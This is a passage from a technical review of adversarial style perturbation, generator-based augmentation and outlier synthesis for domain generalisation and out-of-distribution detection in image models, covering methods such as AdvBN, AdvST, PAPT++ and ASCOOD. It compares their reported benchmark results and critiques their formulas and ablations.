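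On PACS, with three training domains, DecAug scored 82.4%, compared with 79.1% for ERM. Without the perturbation it scored 79.6%, so most of the gain depends on the perturbation. Accuracy also depended strongly on the size of the perturbation, ε, rising from 79.4% at ε = 0.01 to 82.4% at 1, then falling to 80.6% at 10 and 73.1% at 100.

On NICO, DecAug raised accuracy from 75.9% to 85.2% for animals and from 74.5% to 80.1% for vehicles. JiGen, which trains a network to reassemble shuffled pieces of images and needs no context labels, came within 0.7 points of DecAug on both. On Colored MNIST, Bai and colleagues added DecAug to IRM and reached 69.6%, compared with 17.1% for ERM. However, IRM alone reached 66.9%, and the difference of 2.7 points is about as large as the spread between runs.

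### When the statistics carry the class

Methods that perturb feature statistics keep the original label, on the assumption that a channel's mean and spread carry no information about the class. Suppose that two kinds of fruit have the same shape and differ only in their average redness. Their images are identical after normalisation, so the more a model learns to ignore the statistics, the worse it distinguishes the fruits, and a model that ignores them completely can only guess.

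The perturbation preserves the order of values within a channel but can change the order between channels. A pixel with red at 0.6 and green at 0.4 looks reddish. If the search lowers the mean of the red channel by 0.2 and raises that of the green channel by the same amount, the values swap and the pixel looks greenish. This can make a ripe tomato look unripe while the image is still labelled "ripe". A person may attribute the change to odd lighting if the background has shifted too, but a close-up has no background to judge by.

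Hidden statistics put texture at risk as well. To see what AdvBN does, Shu and colleagues passed perturbed features through a decoder that turns them back into images. In one, a zebra has lost its stripes. In another, a dog's fur has become smooth. A zebra without stripes looks much like a horse, and training would still label it "zebra". (The pictures come from a different network, VGG-19, and a decoder may handle unfamiliar features badly, so they only indicate what the ResNet-50 trained on.)

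The risk should grow with depth. A ResNet averages each channel of its last feature map over all positions and passes only these channel means to the final classifier. The means therefore contain everything the model uses to choose a class, so it is wrong to call them style at this depth.

Most of the experiments found that perturbing the deepest position helped least. In Shu and colleagues' comparison of three positions, AdvBN did worst at the deepest. All three models also trained with AutoAugment, a set of ordinary image transformations, and at the deepest position AdvBN scored below AutoAugment alone on corrupted, filtered and sketched images. Kim and Han likewise found the smallest gain before the last residual block, where accuracy on PACS was 80.5%, compared with 83.0% at either of the two earlier positions. The exception is ASA, which did best with all six positions, including the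 one just before the final averaging. At that position, noise on the standard deviation has no effect because it leaves the averages unchanged, and noise on the means goes straight into the classifier, so the perturbation is better described as ordinary noise regularisation than as a new style.

In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (December 2025), Nam, Kim and colleagues compared style and content perturbations in models that keep adapting to unlabelled images after deployment and often become overconfident. For corrupted CIFAR10 images, they created 20 perturbed versions of each image's features and used the predictions on them to estimate how likely the original prediction was to be correct. They perturbed style by adding random noise to the means and standard deviations of an early layer, and content by adding it to the normalised values and then restoring the original statistics.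 Perturbing content gave more than four times the calibration error, which is the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

The result supports the view that early statistics matter less for the class than the pattern that remains when they are removed. However, the two perturbations may not be comparable in size. In Nam and colleagues' final method, the noise on the pattern is as large as the pattern's variation within the image, while the noise on the statistics matches the differences between images in the batch. If the experiment used similarly unequal noise, this would make perturbing the statistics look less harmful. The noise was also random, whereas an adversarial search would look for the statistics that the class prediction depends on.

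Nam and colleagues found that statistics from the network's first three blocks gave similar results, but those from the fourth gave much higher errors, which they attribute to the greater amount of content in deep layers. Their method, SICL, uses early statistics and estimates confidence as the share of perturbed versions that keep the original prediction, with a correction for models that respond only to style. Its calibration error was on average 13 percentage points lower than that of earlier methods. The score can also help to reject unknown inputs, because their predictions tend to change more often. When handwritten digits were mixed into a test stream of CIFAR10 images, using SICL to filter them out of the adaptation raised accuracy on the known classes from 75.4% to 76.4%.

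The accuracy gains elsewhere in this section provide little evidence about mislabelled samples, because the benchmarks rarely depend on colour. The seven classes of PACS are dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people, all with distinctive shapes. Person re-identification, the task of finding the same person in pictures from different cameras, is a harder test because clothing colour is an obvious clue. Zhang and colleagues trained on one such dataset and tested on another. ASA raised the mean average precision, a measure of how highly the correct matches rank, from 27.9 to 33.2, and from 25.0 to 32.0 with the datasets swapped. The cameras evidently differ enough in lighting and colour balance for the method to help. Much of the useful colour information may also survive, since a dark coat remains darker than light trousers after the change.

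### New styles for single objects

In segmentation without named classes, recolouring an object cannot make its label wrong in this way. Segment Anything (SAM) is a family of models that outline whatever object a user points to. The correct answer is a mask that marks the object's pixels, and a car's mask is the same whether the car is red or green. Recolouring can still cause a problem if it makes the object match its surroundings, because the correct mask then follows an invisible edge.

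*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues, May 2026) applies adversarial styles to SAM2, the second version of Segment Anything. Its method, RUAC, takes the mean and standard deviation of the three colour channels within each object's mask, again six numbers. A small network uses SAM2's features to predict how to change these numbers, and coordinates the changes when an image contains several objects. The background keeps its original colours. Waterbirds would need the reverse, but changing only the objects suits a model that should find an object whatever its colour.

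A second network then bends the image slightly, especially at boundaries and thin parts, and applies the same distortion to the correct mask so that the two still match. Both networks learn through gradient reversal, as in ASA, and a bound limits the size of their changes. They are active only during training. Their objective rewards segmentation errors and mismatches between the model's uncertainty and its errors, because Zhou and colleagues want the model to be uncertain about the pixels it gets wrong. SAM2 gives only one confidence score for a whole mask, so they replaced its mask decoder with one that estimates uncertainty for each pixel.

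They trained on single frames from one video dataset, MOSE, and tested without further training on 23 other datasets, including scientific images and pictures from head-mounted cameras. They report better segmentation across these datasets and a stronger correlation between uncertainty and error. These results reflect the new decoder and the distortions as well as the styles.

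## Searching for hard styles with transformations and image generators

RUAC recolours an object and bends its outline slightly, but like the other searches over pixels or channel statistics, it cannot give the object a new background, show it from another side or redraw it in ink. Researchers have since searched over the settings of ordinary image operations, the weights of a network that restyles pictures, and the prompts or weights of a text-to-image generator. These searches produce a wider range of images, but the images are less closely tied to a labelled original. A generator can draw a picture from the class name alone, and the label is then wrong if the picture does not show that class.

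### Image operations with adjustable settings

Many training programs already apply random operations to their images, such as changing the hue, shifting the picture or cutting out a square. Zheng, Huai and Zhang (2023), in *AdvST*, search over the settings of such operations. AdvST chains several of them into a transformation τ with settings ω. For each image, the program draws a chain length at random, then a chain of that length, and adjusts ω by gradient ascent on

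$$\ell(\theta;(x',y))-\lambda\lVert v'-v\rVert_2^2+\beta h(x'),\qquad x'=\tau(x;\omega)$$

where v and v′ are the classifier's deep features for the original and the transformed image, and h is the entropy of the prediction. This is essentially ME-ADA's objective, with settings in place of pixels.

The gradient with respect to a setting is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\omega}=\sum_i\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial\omega}$$

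If the operation adds ω to every pixel, the last factor is always 1, and the search shifts brightness much as AdvStyle does. If it rotates the picture, the last factor is the rate at which pixel i changes as the picture turns, and the search can also move edges and shapes.

A transformation has only a few settings, but each search step still takes about as much compute as a training step, as in ADA. With T search steps per image, an epoch takes roughly 1 + T times the usual compute. To save memory, the program keeps only the synthetic images from the last two to five rounds.

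AdvST gives every transformed image its original label, even if the transformation destroys the object, for example by cutting out the duck's head. Only the feature penalty discourages such transformations, and as in ADA, the penalty doesn't distinguish content from style.

### Fixed transformations with a learned adjustment

Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, use similar operations but choose them by hand. Their method, BiSDG, makes five altered copies of the training data, each with three operations. For example, one copy uses rotation, translation and shear, and another uses inversion, posterisation and histogram equalisation. BiSDG then learns how to adjust the classifier's features to each copy.

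An encoder reads the features of a whole batch and outputs a scale γ and a shift β for every feature. The model normalises each feature with the batch's mean and standard deviation, then applies γ and β. AdvBN chooses such numbers to raise the loss, whereas BiSDG chooses them to lower it on the altered copies. With Θ for the classifier's weights and ψ for the encoder's, the training problem is

$$\min_\psi \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\psi,\Theta^*(\psi))\quad\text{where}\quad \Theta^*(\psi)=\arg\min_\Theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}(\Theta,\psi)$$

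The inner loss measures performance on the original images, and the outer loss measures it on the five copies. The program approximates the inner solution with one training step, then updates the encoder to reduce the outer loss after this step. The inner loss also includes an adversarial term, which penalises the largest change in the prediction that a perturbation of Euclidean length 1 or less can cause.

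Heidari and colleagues compared BiSDG with earlier methods on three benchmarks. They trained a small network on 10,000 MNIST digits and a ResNet-18 on the photographs in PACS and DomainNet. The table gives average accuracy on the remaining domains. RandAugment applies random operations without searching.

| Method | Digits | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 66.4% | 44.6% | 26.3% |
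| ADA | 54.6% | 37.8% | 24.3% |
| ME-ADA | 59.3% | 39.6% | 24.7% |
| AdvST | 80.1% | 64.1% | 27.1% |
| BiSDG | 82.7% | 65.3% | 28.3% |

Random operations beat both adversarial pixel searches on all three benchmarks, so what was varied mattered more here than whether the variation was adversarial. AdvST improved on RandAugment by 13.7 points on digits and 19.5 on PACS, but by only 0.8 on DomainNet. Some of these gains may come not from the search but from the contrastive and entropy terms that Zheng and colleagues also added to the training loss. On USPS, AdvST reached 94.8% and BiSDG 96.0%, compared with 76.9% for ERM.

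BiSDG leads AdvST by 1.2 to 2.6 points, but the source of that lead is unclear. Without the adversarial term, BiSDG's accuracy on digits fell to 79.2%, slightly below AdvST. Heidari and colleagues removed only one other component, the normalisation step, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. They did not remove the encoder or replace the bi-level training with ordinary joint training. The encoder also takes a whole batch of images as input. If it does so at test time, as the formulas imply, BiSDG has information about the test domain that a model classifying single images lacks.

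### A network that learns to restyle

Image operations can only make changes that someone has already programmed. L2D, a method from 2021, instead trains a network called a "style-complement module" to convert training images to another style. Heidari and colleagues say that L2D uses mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, to vary the style while keeping the meaning. With PACS photographs as the source and the same type of classifier, L2D averaged 52.5% accuracy, well above ADA but below AdvST.

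Zheng and colleagues suggest that such networks are limited because they are trained only on the source images and so produce styles related to them. An operation such as inverting the colours, by contrast, can introduce a style that the source does not contain. A generator trained on a much larger collection of images can do this too, and can also draw new backgrounds and viewpoints.

### PAPT: learning prompts for new styles

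A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Developers train the model's network to predict the noise they have added to real images. In a text-to-image model, the network also takes a written prompt as input, which steers the image towards what the prompt describes.

In *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) add training images made with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. They presented the work at a 2025 conference and posted it online in June 2026. Their method, PAPT, keeps the diffusion model's weights unchanged and learns vectors that take the place of ordinary words in a prompt.

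PAPT first learns one vector for each class. It puts the vector into the prompt "a photo of a \*" and adjusts it until the diffusion model can denoise the source images of that class. It then builds a store of styles, starting with a few named by hand, such as watercolour and oil painting. For each new style, it learns a vector † in the prompt "a photo of a \* in the style of †" by minimising

$$-\log p^c_k+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p^d_i$$

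Here p^c_k is the estimated probability that the generated image belongs to class k, p^d_i is the probability that it has style i from the store, and λ is 10. The method adds the new style to the store and searches for the next one. Finally, it trains the classifier on the source and generated images together.

Xu and colleagues intend the second term to make each new style unlike all the stored ones, but the printed formula does something else. The style probabilities add up to one, so an image cannot have a low probability for every style. With three stored styles, the sum is −3.3 if the image resembles all of them equally, and −9.2 if one style has 98% and the others 1% each. Minimising it favours an image that clearly matches one stored style. Reversing the sign would favour an image that matches none in particular. (The code may differ from the formula.)

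PAPT is adversarial only in the sense that a new style competes with earlier ones. The search does not use the classifier's loss, so the program may produce styles that the classifier already handles well.

### PAPT++: adding the classifier's loss

*PAPT++* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) added the classifier to the search. The new version learns weights instead of prompts, using LoRA, which leaves a large network's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

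Before any adversarial search, PAPT++ makes reference images for each class. The prompt is "a photo of a [class]" with the ordinary class name. For a batch of B generated images x_b of class k, the program adjusts the LoRA weights to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_b F(x_b,t_k)+\frac{\lambda_{\text{div}}}{B(B-1)}\sum_{b\ne b'}h_b^\top h_{b'}$$

F measures how well the image fits the prompt t_k, as scored by HPSv2, a model trained on human preferences. The vectors h_b are normalised features from DINOv2, a pretrained image model, so the second term penalises images that resemble one another. Without it, the generator repeatedly drew eyeglasses from the front, with similar frames and blurred backgrounds. After 80 steps, the program generates 32 references per class and keeps them fixed.

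Generation and retraining then alternate:

1. Train the classifier on the source images.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and take 10 gradient steps on new LoRA weights to minimise L_den − 0.002 L_risk. L_risk is the classifier's average loss on newly generated images, with the requested class as the label. L_den is the generator's error when it predicts the noise added to reference images.
3. Generate 16 images per class with the new weights, using 50 denoising steps for each image.
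4. Retrain the classifier for 20 epochs on the source and generated images.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for eight rounds, continuing from the latest LoRA weights and using the latest classifier.

For the seven classes of PACS, this makes 112 images per round and 896 in total. OfficeHome, with 65 classes, needs 8,320. (The formula for step 4 uses only the current round's images, but the description of the experiments has images from all rounds accumulating.)

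Sending the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps would take a lot of computing resources. PAPT sent it through only the last step, which turns a slightly noisy image into a clean one. PAPT++ also starts with the last step, but adds an earlier one after every 16 updates so that the loss can influence earlier stages of image generation. At a batch size of one, PAPT++ used 11.7 GB of graphics memory on average and 17.7 GB at its peak, compared with 8.0 and 10.5 GB for PAPT. The comparison covers memory and storage but not running time. The classifier runs without a generator at test time.

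### How firmly the references hold the class

ADA compares each synthetic image with the original it came from. PAPT++ has no original to compare with, since it generates each image from noise and a prompt. L_den instead constrains the generator as a whole, because the generator denoises the references badly if its weights drift too far. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this term does not directly supervise the individual images.

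They prove that L_den controls an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference distribution P_A to the generated distribution P_φ. In this direction, the divergence mainly penalises a generator that can no longer produce the references. Suppose half of the generated images come from P_A and half from some other distribution Q. The density of the mixture is at least half that of P_A everywhere, so the divergence is at most ln 2, or 0.69, whatever Q contains. A large share of the generated images can therefore have the wrong content even when the divergence is small.

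A second theorem bounds the classifier's expected loss on the test domain by its worst-case loss on the allowed generated distributions, plus L_max times a coverage gap. L_max is the largest possible loss, and the gap is the total variation distance between the test distribution and the nearest allowed one. When these two distributions barely overlap, the distance approaches one and the bound exceeds L_max, which is uninformative because the loss can never be larger than L_max. The bound is useful only if the generator already comes close to reproducing the test domain.

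### Results with one training domain

The table gives accuracy on PACS with a ResNet-18. Each column names the training domain, and the score is the average over the other three domains. UDIM favours weights around which the loss changes little, and ProMEA is a prompt-based method from 2025.

| Method | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 65.4% | 64.2% | 33.7% | 34.2% | 49.3% |
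| L2D | 76.9% | 77.9% | 52.3% | 53.7% | 65.2% |
| UDIM | 80.5% | 80.3% | 60.9% | 65.6% | 71.8% |
| ProMEA | 82.6% | 81.4% | 61.1% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| PAPT | 69.8% | 78.6% | 62.1% | 80.3% | 72.7% |
| PAPT++ | 70.0% | 80.5% | 61.1% | 82.2% | 73.4% |

PAPT++ has the best average because of its result when trained on sketches. Over the other three training domains it averages 70.5%, compared with 73.9% for UDIM and 75.0% for ProMEA. When trained on paintings, even L2D is almost seven points ahead of PAPT++. AdvST and BiSDG are missing from this comparison, but when trained on photographs they score 64.1% and 65.3%, both higher than PAPT++. L2D's score with photographs is nearly the same in both papers, which suggests that the tests are comparable.

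On OfficeHome, with a ResNet-50, PAPT++ averaged 65.4%, PAPT 62.0%, ProMEA 60.3% and ERM 54.5%. PAPT++ beat ERM by 18 points when trained on clip art, but by only 4.5 when trained on photographs, where ProMEA did better than PAPT++.

VLCS combines four collections of photographs with five shared classes. With a ResNet-18, PAPT++ averaged 74.2% on VLCS, PAPT 73.4%, ProMEA 67.5% and ERM 59.6%. But when the source was VOC2007, ERM scored higher than PAPT++, with 76.7% against 73.1%.

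In the CIFAR10 experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on clean images and tested on corrupted ones. It scored 68.9% with ERM, 74.1% with PAPT, 75.3% with the best version of UDIM and 82.3% with PAPT++. The standard deviation for PAPT++ ranged from 1.9 to 3.1 points, depending on how severe the corruption was.

### What the pretrained generator contributes

The sketch results may simply reflect Stable Diffusion's ability to generate photographs, since a model trained on sketches is tested on photographs, paintings and cartoons. Xu and colleagues' own ablation of PAPT, in which they added its parts one at a time and retrained the classifier on PACS, supports this explanation.

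| Training images | Art | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 58.6% | 66.4% | 34.0% | 27.5% | 46.6% |
| Plus images from "a photo of a [class]" | 59.2% | 68.8% | 40.2% | 66.9% | 58.8% |
| With learned classes and hand-named styles | 68.9% | 71.6% | 55.6% | 69.4% | 66.3% |
| With one learned style | 69.0% | 75.6% | 58.7% | 77.6% | 70.2% |
| With further learned styles | 69.8% | 78.6% | 62.1% | 80.3% | 72.7% |

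The plain prompt, with no learning or search, more than doubles the accuracy of the model trained on sketches, but it adds only 0.6 points for the model trained on paintings and 6.2 for the one trained on photographs. Averaged over all four training domains, it accounts for almost half of PAPT's total gain of 26.1 points, and the learned styles account for about a quarter. On VLCS, where every test domain consists of photographs, the plain prompt accounts for 6.3 of the 11.4 points gained and the learned styles for 4.3.

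The hand-named styles may also resemble the test domains, since oil paintings and watercolours are close to the art images in PACS. Xu and colleagues tried two other sets of starting styles, and the average changed by at most 0.6 points. But these sets also include art styles, with ink drawing in one and line art and pastel in the other, so the test shows only that the exact choice of words matters little.

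PAPT++ relies on the generator even more directly, because it makes its references from class names without using the source images. To isolate the effect of the classifier's loss, Xu and colleagues set the weight of L_risk to zero and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy fell from 73.43% to 72.67% on PACS and from 74.21% to 72.25% on VLCS. This adversarial term therefore accounts for 0.76 of the 26.83 points that PAPT++ gained over source-only training on PACS, and for 1.96 of the 12.26 points it gained on VLCS.

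These small contributions are also uneven. On PACS, the term raised accuracy by 3.7 points for sketches and 1.5 for cartoons, but lowered it for paintings and photographs. On VLCS, the model trained on Caltech101 gained 8.7 points, while the other three lost 0.3 on average. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

Removing the whole classifier-guided stage caused a larger drop, 5.9 points on PACS, but little of it came from losing adversarial guidance. Without L_risk, the stage still generates fresh images in eight rounds and retrains the classifier each time, and this alone recovered 5.2 of the 5.9 points.

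ERM, L2D and UDIM don't have access to this generator or the large collection of images it was trained on, so a comparison with them measures the effect of outside data as much as the effect of the search method. The test domains are also "unseen" only by the classifier, since the generator may well have trained on similar images.

### When the picture no longer matches the label

A generator rewarded for the classifier's mistakes can produce difficult images of the requested class, but it can also produce images of something else. Xu and colleagues describe the typical failures as noise, distorted textures and drift away from the requested class. They measured drift in the generated PACS images by counting how often CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, chose the requested class. They also measured the loss of the ResNet-18 classifier that guided the search and of a separate ResNet-50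 classifier.

| Version of PAPT++ | Agreement with CLIP | Loss, guiding classifier | Loss, separate classifier | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 90.3% | 0.76 | 3.76 | 67.49% |
| Without L_risk | 93.1% | 0.78 | 6.05 | 72.67% |
| Without L_den | 61.8% | 0.93 | 7.30 | 70.65% |
| Full method | 87.5% | 0.79 | 6.70 | 73.43% |

When the references did not constrain the generator, CLIP assigned 38% of its images to another class. With the references, the share was 12.5%, or about 112 of the 896 images. Leaving out both the references and the adversarial term would have given about 62, so the search for harder images nearly doubled the number of doubtful labels.

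The adversarial term was meant to raise the guiding classifier's loss, but raised it only from 0.78 to 0.79. The separate classifier's loss rose more, from 6.05 to 6.70, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the images are difficult for other models too. However, wrong labels also produce a high loss, and agreement with CLIP fell at the same time, so the increase could reflect mislabelled images rather than hard ones.

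CLIP also makes classification errors. It may misclassify a correctly drawn dog in an unusual style, which would overstate the drift. If it has to choose among the seven classes, it will also sometimes choose the requested one for a picture with no recognisable object, which would understate the drift. The generator encodes its prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so the two may share errors. A sample of images labelled by people would give a more independent estimate.

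Using CLIP to check that an image shows the intended class also does not test the background. Most photographs of ducks contain water, so a generator prompted with "a photo of a duck" will probably include water too. The image would pass the CLIP check, and a classifier trained on many such images could learn to rely on the background, like one trained on Waterbirds.

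## Making outliers by changing class content

When PAPT++ generates an image of something other than the requested class, the training label is wrong. An outlier, however, should depart from the requested class. It should also keep the style of the training images without showing another known class. For Waterbirds, a good outlier would be a lake with no bird. HOOD searches for such content changes with a learned encoder, though its perturbations may be too small to change the object.

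### Too close and too odd

Training a model to reject an outlier that still shows a known class teaches it to reject valid images. An outlier can also be so unusual that the model learns nothing from it about realistic unknowns. Regmi's experiments in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (2024), also titled *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, show both problems. The training data were a version of Waterbirds with about 90% of the birds on their usual backgrounds. Regmi altered copies of these images, trained classifiers to be uncertain about the copies, and tested whether the classifiers rejected land and water scenes without birds.

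| Alteration of the training images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no outliers | 60.4% | 77.2% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.01 | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 0.05 | 36.5% | 89.9% |
| Gaussian noise, strength 10 | 49.9% | 86.4% |
| Shuffling the 5% most influential pixels | 13.2% | 97.4% |
| Shuffling the 30% most influential pixels | 28.0% | 94.5% |
| Shuffling all pixels | 45.2% | 89.3% |

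With very weak noise, the copies are still ordinary photographs of birds, and detection is worse than with no outliers. Shuffling every pixel removes both the bird and the lake, leaving what looks like television static and has little in common with an empty lake. FPR95 is then more than three times as high as when shuffling only 5% of the pixels.

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case of the first error in *BOOD*. They took features of CIFAR100 training images that lay close to a decision boundary, turned the unchanged features back into pictures, and trained a detector to treat the pictures as unknown. Its AUROC was 7.8%, meaning that it ranked real unknown images as more familiar than known ones in 92% of pairs, as one would expect if the supposed outliers showed the known classes.

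### ASCOOD adds evidence for the true class

Regmi's method, ASCOOD, starts from the logit z_c, the score that the classifier gives to the correct class before converting its scores to probabilities. It computes the gradient of this logit with respect to the image x and adds a multiple of it:

$$G=\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x},\qquad x'=x+\alpha\,G_{\text{inv}}$$

G_inv is a copy of G that keeps the p_inv per cent of values with the largest magnitude and sets the rest to zero. With p_inv = 10%, nine tenths of the image stays unchanged. The idea is that the largest gradients fall on the bird and the smallest on the scenery, so a large multiplier α destroys the bird without changing the scenery.

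Adding the gradient strengthens the evidence for the class, but the result can still be an outlier. Suppose a linear classifier computes the waterbird logit as z = 3b + l, where b measures the bill and l the lake. The gradient is (3, 1), and keeping only the larger entry gives (3, 0). An image with b = 1 and l = 1 has a logit of 4. Adding the reduced gradient with α = 2 raises b to 7 and the logit to 22. No real duck has a bill value that high, so a person would call the picture broken, but the model is more certain than before that it shows a waterbird. Regmi argues that such confident mistakes make the most useful outliers. In a deep network, however, the gradient describes the logit only near the original image, so a large step may lower the logit.

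ASCOOD generates the outliers afresh for each batch, using the model in training, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{CE}(p,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,\mathcal{U})$$

where p and p′ are the predicted probabilities for the original and the outlier, and 𝒰 gives every class the same probability. The first term rewards correct classification and the second rewards uncertainty about the outlier.

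The paper states that the derivative of the second term with respect to the logit of class k is p′_k − 1/C, for C classes. That is the derivative of the reversed divergence, KL(𝒰‖p′). The difference matters most for confident predictions. With two classes and a 99% prediction on an outlier, the reversed version gives a derivative of 0.49 and the printed one only 0.05, so the loss as printed would do little about the very outliers that ASCOOD is designed to produce. (The code may well use the reversed version.)

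Neural networks can become more confident simply by producing longer feature vectors. To prevent this, ASCOOD standardises each vector to have mean zero and standard deviation σ before the final layer. A vector of m features then always has length σ√(m−1), which is 11.3 for σ = 0.5 and 512 features. Detection on Waterbirds depended heavily on σ, with an FPR95 of 11.4% at σ = 0.5, 34.0% at 0.1 and 51.8% at 2.5, where the spread between runs was 31 points.

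The multiplier α determines which of the two errors is more likely. For Waterbirds, Regmi lowered it from 300 to 30 during training. Early gradients can point to partly wrong places, but a large multiplier still damages the bird. Later in training, smaller changes give harder outliers. This schedule reached an FPR95 of 11.4%, compared with 17.9% for a constant 300 and 35.7% for a constant 10. The share of pixels changed mattered much less. With a constant multiplier, changing the top tenth of the values and changing all of them both gave 17.3%. The gradient is small in most places, so cutting off the small values adds little.

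### Empty scenes and bald men

The main tests of ASCOOD measure whether a model can reject an image when only its background or setting is familiar, as with the bird-free scenes for Waterbirds. In the CelebA test, which uses photographs of celebrities, the classifier separates grey hair from other hair. Most of the people with grey hair are men, and the unknown images show bald men. Neither test includes a new object. A hen on a lake would be harder to reject than an empty lake because it has a bill and feathers, like the known birds.

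| Method | Waterbirds, FPR95 | Waterbirds, AUROC | CelebA, FPR95 | CelebA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 60.4% | 77.2% | 56.0% | 82.5% |
| VOS | 57.7% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 82.6% |
| CIDER | 49.3% | 84.6% | 50.4% | 85.4% |
| Relation | 31.7% | 88.4% | 62.2% | 81.8% |
| ASCOOD | 11.4% | 97.5% | 42.6% | 86.5% |

VOS samples its outliers from a Gaussian distribution. CIDER trains the network to form compact, well-separated clusters of features, and Relation scores an image by its similarity to training images. ASCOOD has the lowest FPR95 of about 30 methods on both datasets, but on CelebA it accepts more than 40% of images of bald men as in-distribution.

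ASCOOD allows several ways of damaging an image, and for the CelebA result Regmi used Gaussian noise rather than the gradient. Adding the gradient gave an FPR95 of 46.6% and an AUROC of 84.1%, which is better than CIDER on FPR95 but worse on AUROC.

On Waterbirds, the best comparison is with pixel shuffling, which uses the gradient to choose pixels but exchanges their colours at random, so it has no adversarial direction. ASCOOD ranks the pixels for shuffling by the sum of exp(G) over the colour channels, which favours pixels with positive gradients over equally influential ones with negative gradients. Shuffling the top 5% gave an FPR95 of 13.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so the direction of the perturbation contributed about two points at most. Shuffling a random 5% gave 19.5%, so using the gradient to choose pixels contributed more.

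Even that random version did far better than ordinary training, and the improvement is hard to explain by the removal of class content. Exchanging the colours of about 2,500 scattered pixels in a 224 by 224 image leaves a duck speckled but still recognisable. By the standard for a valid outlier, these samples should have done harm. Part of the improvement may come from the standardised features or from the detection score. On Waterbirds, ASCOOD uses the ODIN score, which rescales the logits and slightly adjusts the image before computing the top-class probability. But the weak-noise model had the same kind of training and did badly, so the speckled images must have helped in a way that barely altered images did not.

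Regmi also compared ASCOOD with ordinary outlier exposure, using photographs of cars as the outliers. Outlier exposure reached an FPR95 of 33.3% on Waterbirds. The car photographs lack both the birds and most of the scenery in Waterbirds, so photographs of empty landscapes would have made a stronger baseline.

### Aircraft, cars and the direction of the gradient

Regmi used photographs of 100 aircraft types and 196 car models to test detection of unknown classes that closely resemble the known ones. Regmi left 10 of the aircraft types and 46 of the car models out of training and used them as the unknown classes. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC.

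| Outliers used in training | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| None, top-class probability | 63.8% / 80.5% | 58.2% / 87.1% |
| VOS | 57.3% / 85.4% | 63.2% / 86.4% |
| Shuffling influential pixels | 48.0% / 83.9% | 63.8% / 85.4% |
| Subtracting the gradient | 50.2% / 83.6% | 60.2% / 86.3% |
| Adding the gradient | 47.9% / 89.8% | 40.8% / 91.9% |

Here the direction clearly matters. Adding the gradient beats subtracting it by 6.1 AUROC points on aircraft and 5.6 on cars, several times the spread between runs. FPR95 also improves by 19 points on cars, but on aircraft the three versions of ASCOOD have FPR95 scores too close to separate. Compared with ordinary training, classification accuracy rises from 87.9% to 89.6% on aircraft and from 92.7% to 94.2% on cars.

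Regmi argues that both directions destroy the content if α is large enough, and that adding the gradient leaves the model more confident, so it needs more correction. The first claim is doubtful because α is only 0.1 for aircraft and cars (though an appendix gives the best value as 1), compared with at least 30 for Waterbirds. Unless the gradients are hundreds of times larger on the aircraft and car datasets, the perturbation is tiny and the "outlier" is a normal photograph of a known aircraft.

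If so, the method works here for a different reason. The classification loss rewards high confidence on the real photograph, and the outlier loss penalises high confidence a short distance away, in the direction where confidence would otherwise rise fastest. Together they push the model's confidence to peak around the real images, which would help it reject an unfamiliar aircraft that shares most features with a known one. This explanation fits the results better than the removal of content does, but confirming it would require checking what the perturbed photographs look like to people.

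The gradient direction did not work best on every dataset. On CIFAR100 it gave an FPR95 of 39.2%, worse than the 29.9% from shuffling influential pixels. RotPred, a competing method that also trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated, scored 35.6%, so ASCOOD beats it with shuffling but not with the gradient direction. On CIFAR10, shuffling a random fifth of the pixels did best, at 7.7%. Regmi suggests that the gradient is less reliable on CIFAR100 because the classifier is right only about 77% of the time. ASCOOD's headline results use gradient addition on four datasets and shuffling or noise on the other three, in each case whichever did best in the published comparison.

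### When the influential pixels show the background

ASCOOD assumes that the pixels that influence the class score show the class content, which is false for a model that relies on the background. If the linear example is instead z = b + 3l, the lake counts three times as much as the bill. The larger half of the gradient is then (0, 3), so the perturbation distorts the lake and leaves the bird unchanged. Training on this image teaches the model to be uncertain about an unaltered duck because its surroundings look strange, and doesn't correct the model's reliance on the lake.

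The detection results suggest that this did not happen throughout training. A model that had been shown only intact birds on ruined backgrounds would be unlikely to reject clean scenes without birds, yet ASCOOD rejects nearly nine in ten of them. The network may have responded to birds from the start, because it had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. In Regmi's examples from late in training, the birds are the altered part.

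Average accuracy hardly changed, at 93.6% with ASCOOD and 93.7% without. The average would not reveal a drop in accuracy on waterbirds on land, a small group and the one most at risk from outliers of this kind. Accuracy for each combination of bird and background would be more informative, as would a count of the altered pixels inside the bird's outline. The Waterbirds dataset is unusually suitable for such a count because its makers cut the birds out of other photographs and so had their outlines.

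### BOOD crosses the decision boundary

BOOD moves in roughly the opposite direction to ASCOOD. It raises the classification loss ℓ, whose gradient is

$$\nabla \ell=-\nabla z_c+\sum_k p_k\nabla z_k$$

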